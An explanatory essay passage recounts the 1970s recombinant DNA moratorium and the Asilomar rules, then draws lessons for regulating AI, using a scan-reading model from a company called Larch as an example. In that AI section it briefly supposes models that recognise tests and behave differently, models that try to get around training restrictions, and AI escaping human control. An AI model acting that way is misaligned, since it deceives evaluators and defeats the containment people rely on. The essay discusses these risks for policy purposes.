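In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried about putting genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory that had been planning such work complied.

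In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the research could restart under precautions that matched its estimated danger. Experiments that seemed harmless needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms, weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, or both. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do yet. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, turned these recommendations into detailed rules in June 1976.

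The rules also made it possible to learn whether the fears were justified. In a high-security laboratory, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The virus was much less infectious in this form than by itself. Officials relaxed the rules substantially from 1979 because of experiments like this and several years without a known illness from the research.

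Nobody has measured both errors here as researchers have for medicines or reactors. The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, so it probably delayed medicine very little. The rules that followed were a greater burden. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England because it had no suitable facility at home. Genentech succeeded first using synthetic DNA, which the rules didn't cover. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and thought the danger had been imaginary. He may have been right about the danger, but by then he knew much more than anyone did in 1974.

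The pause also had a large gap, because a voluntary agreement among scientists who publish their work could not restrain a state that intended to hide its own. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building a secret biological weapons programme that later used the new techniques.

### What carries over to AI

Drug regulators can learn from trials because every patient in the treatment group takes the same substance, which doesn't behave differently when someone is watching. Some parts of a decision about AI can be tested in a similar way. A company such as Larch could run its scan reader on 100,000 old scans and count the tumours it missed. The same method couldn't measure the risk that the model would help someone attack a hospital, because attackers change their methods and the next version of the model may have different abilities. Even results that can be counted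 are less reliable when a model can recognise a test.

Another advantage of the vaccine programmes was that clots struck people one at a time. American officials could react after six cases because the risk per dose did not rise as more people were vaccinated. Thousands of copies of an AI model share the same faults, so one successful attack could hit many hospitals on the same day. AI companies have had smaller warnings, including the attack on Hugging Face, and treating these as officials treated the first clots seems sensible. But the worst failure may not come after a series of mild ones.

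The biggest difference between the nuclear and AI cases is in the base rates. The calculation for Germany's reactors rests on only three accidents, and no one has even one case of an AI system escaping human control. But data on everyday harms, such as bad medical advice, can be collected, and a developer or regulator that doesn't collect it has little excuse.

Whether a decision and its effects can be reversed also matters. Italy could resume vaccinations within days and Japan could restart its reactors, though neither could bring back people who had died in the meantime. A pause in selling access to an AI model is about as easy to end as a pause in vaccinations. Releasing the model's weights is more like letting a new organism out of the laboratory, since nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. The Asilomar scientists feared that outcome and chose to keep working behind barriers,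 with stricter ones for more dangerous work. AI companies do something similar when they restrict a model's internet access during training, but a model, unlike a bacterium, might try to get around the restrictions.

Finally, the FDA can keep a drug from every American pharmacy, whoever makes it. No agency can yet do that for AI models, and none could do it worldwide. Competing suppliers also limited the harm from the vaccine pause, because people could take Pfizer's vaccine while officials investigated Johnson & Johnson's. Patients waiting for Larch's scan reader might use a rival's. But the Pfizer vaccine didn't cause the same clots, whereas a rival model that finds tumours as well as Larch's may also be as capable of hacking into hospitals' computers.
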